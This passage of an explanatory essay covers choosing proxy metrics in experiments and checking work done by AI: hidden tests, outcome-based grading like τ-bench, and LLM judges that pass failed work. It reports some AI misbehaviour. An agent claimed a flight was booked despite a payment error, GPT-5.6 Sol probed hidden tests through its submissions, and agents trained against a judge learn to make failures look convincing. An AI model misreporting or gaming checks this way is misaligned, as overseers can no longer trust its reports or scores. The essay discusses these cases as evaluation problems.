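Here the score is (12 − 4) / 20 = 0.4. It leaves out the 25 tests in which clicks rose and sales showed no clear change. Some of these may be small gains that the tests couldn't detect, but others are probably shortfalls, so the shop should look at the whole bottom row.

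Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, print a similar table of 554 tests. Its numbers are synthetic, so the proxy score of about 0.59 that follows from them says nothing about any real product. Their real results come from 307 tests of a recommendation system:

| Proxy | Sensitivity | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1 | 6% | 0.61 |
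| Measure 2 | 37% | 0.22 |
| Measure 3 | 17% | 0.10 |
| Weighted combination | 18% | 0.67 |

The measure that changed most often predicted the long-term outcome poorly, and the best single predictor rarely changed. Zito and colleagues found the same trade-off across 70 measures and over 300 tests. Their outcome was daily active users, and an early reading of it agreed best with the long-term result but was the least sensitive measure. Their combined proxy was 8.5 times as sensitive as that early reading. In more than 500 later tests, the proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the long-term outcome, though it did in under 1% of tests in other analyses.

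Tripuraneni and colleagues put both properties into one formula:

proxy quality = r / √(1 + noise / spread)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. The noise is the variance of the chance error in a test, and the spread is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across tests. Suppose repeat purchases have an r of 0.9 and noise eight times their spread, while clicks have an r of 0.5 and noise a quarter of their spread. The quality is 0.30 for repeat purchases and 0.45 for clicks. With 16 times as many people in the test, the noise falls to a sixteenth, and the quality becomes 0.73 for repeat purchases and 0.50 for clicks. Clicks are therefore the better proxy in the small test, and repeat purchases are better in the large one.

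Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes using both when the company can observe the outcome during the test but can't measure it precisely:

blended effect = a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the outcome

The proxy's weight, a, is larger if the proxy followed the outcome closely in past tests, and it shrinks as the test gets bigger. Chou calculated the best weights for a Netflix programme that aimed to increase plays and used clicks as the proxy. With 5 million people per group, the best weights were 52% on clicks and 48% on plays. Below about 2 million, all the weight went on clicks, and at 25 million, about 90% went on plays.

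In Chou's simulations, relying on the proxy alone led to more false positives as tests got larger, unless the proxy and the outcome were perfectly correlated. A larger test detects smaller changes in clicks, including changes that don't increase plays. Blending reduces this problem, but the Netflix weights are based on only 15 past tests.

According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix also used 123 past tests to compare rules for deciding which changes to launch. It adopted a new proxy as a result and has since computed that proxy for 257 tests.

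### When AI makes the changes

All these methods assume that new changes resemble the old ones, and AI can break that assumption. Athey and colleagues warn that an index based on informative adverts will mislead a company that switches to clickbait. Suppose the shop's staff wrote all its past headlines and described the products accurately, and 4% of people who clicked bought something. For the AI-written kettle headline, which raised clicks from 5,000 to 6,000, the index predicts that orders will rise from 200 to 240, but they actually fell to 180. More data about old headlines wouldn't correct this error, because the new one attracts clicks in a different way.

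Athey and colleagues suggest adding the time people spend on the website. Suppose half of the 5,000 people who clicked on the old headline stayed for over a minute, 8% of those bought a kettle, and nobody else did. If 2,300 of the 6,000 people who clicked on the new headline stay that long, the prediction becomes 184 orders. This method stops working if someone also trains the model to keep people on the page.

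Selection adds to the problem, because the best-scoring of a thousand AI-written headlines is more likely to be a rare one that people click on for the wrong reasons. The shop needs to evaluate its proxy separately on AI-made changes. Until it has enough of them, it needs to run a sample of its tests of these changes long enough to see the effect on sales. It may also need to check the proxy for different kinds of customer, since a proxy can work on average and fail for some groups. *PROXIMA* (2026) describes a method for finding these groups.

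### Checking documents and code

Companies rarely run A/B tests on reports or code changes, but they can review a random sample of finished work, some made with AI and some without. Experts check the substance without knowing who made it, for example by recalculating figures or opening the references. If managers chose what to review, they would probably overlook work that looks polished but is wrong. The sample includes human work as a baseline. Maintainers in METR's study also rejected some human code, and without that comparison METR would have overstated how many rejections were due to AI.

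If 5% of AI-assisted reports contain a serious error, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. Comparing error rates takes a much larger sample. To reliably detect a difference between 5% and 10%, a firm would need to review about 430 AI-assisted reports and 430 unassisted ones. Reviewers may also recognise AI's style, or miss errors even when they can check the work, as many of the evaluators of AI-written programs did. The comparison will also favour AI if staff use it mainly for easy tasks, which the firm can avoid by assigning tasks at random where possible.

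For code, a team can also keep some tests where the agent can neither read nor change them. Suppose an agent's changes pass 95% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones, while human changes pass 90% and 85%. A manager who saw only the visible test results would prefer the agent. Hidden tests can still miss important cases or require details that the task never mentioned. Information about them can also leak, as when GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. Even without cheating, a team that revises its code after each hidden score gradually fits the code to those tests, so it needs fresh ones for the final check.

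The most direct way to find the gap is to check what the work achieved. τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, compares the database at the end of a conversation with the correct final state. In one conversation, the booking tool returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent reported that it had booked the flight. The database check recorded a failure that someone reading only the agent's message would have counted as a success.

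Such checks are harder in live systems, where a company can't issue a real refund just to grade an agent. The outcome of business advice may take years to appear. A firm can shorten the wait by asking for a forecast in every report, such as the recommended brand's sales next quarter, and checking it when the figures arrive.

### AI judges that pass failed work

Outcome checks are slow and costly, so many developers have one language model judge another's work. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a judge passes failed work. They started with general written criteria, used conversations with known outcomes to find the judge's mistakes, and had a model rewrite the criteria to correct them. After several rounds, they kept the version that did best on a separate set of conversations.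 Under the new criteria, the judge had to look for evidence such as tool errors and confirmation that the agent had done what the customer asked.

| | General criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Failed customer-service conversations that the judge passed | 9 of 52 (17.3%) | 6 of 52 (11.5%) |
| Failed shopping tasks that the judge passed | 23 of 47 (48.9%) | 22 of 47 (46.8%) |
| Successful customer-service conversations that the judge failed | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

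According to the abstract, the rewritten criteria reduced false passes in customer service by roughly half, but the number fell from 9 conversations to 6, which is a third. The difference in overall accuracy isn't statistically significant. Even with the rewritten criteria, only two of the eight customer-service conversations that the judge passed had succeeded. The same small model, with 7 billion parameters, was both agent and judge, so a stronger judge might do much better.

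A company can correct for a judge's errors by measuring them on work whose outcome it knows:

true success rate = (pass rate − share of failures passed) / (share of successes passed − share of failures passed)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of an agent's successes and 20% of its failures, and its overall pass rate is 76%. The true success rate is then (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 80%. Now suppose the developers train the agent against this judge, and the agent's failures become so convincing that the judge passes half of them. If the pass rate is still 76%, the true success rate has fallen to (0.76 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 65%. The old error rates would still give 80%, so the developers have to remeasure the judge's error rates on recent work.

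### When the check becomes a target

Any new measure that affects training, selection or pay becomes another target. If a shop rewards its headline model for orders and penalises it for returns, the model may learn to sell cheap products that disappoint customers but aren't worth sending back. A measure used only for checking is safer, but if managers act on it often enough, staff and developers will start working towards it too.

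One response is to change the measures regularly, because a trick that works on one may not work on the next. Zito and colleagues refit their proxy every five or six months, partly in case the effects they are testing have changed. Changing measures doesn't help if they all have the same weakness, for instance if confident prose raises scores on all of them. It also makes results harder to compare over time, unless the company uses the old and new measures side by side for a while.

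Closely examining a random sample of reports shows a firm how common bad ones are without checking them all, as long as consultants can't tell which reports will be examined. Sampling also makes gaming riskier, but it may deter very little. Suppose a consultant saves a day by not verifying a report, and the firm examines 5% of reports. The consultant still comes out ahead on average unless getting caught leaves them more than 19 days worse off, and few firms would impose such a penalty.

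Companies can also limit optimisation pressure by generating fewer drafts or stopping training earlier. They can choose the limit using a measure that plays no part in training or selection. In Gans's example, picking the best-scoring answer from four instead of a hundred nearly doubles average quality. It also slightly lowers the proxy score, so a manager who sees only that score will think stopping at four was a mistake.
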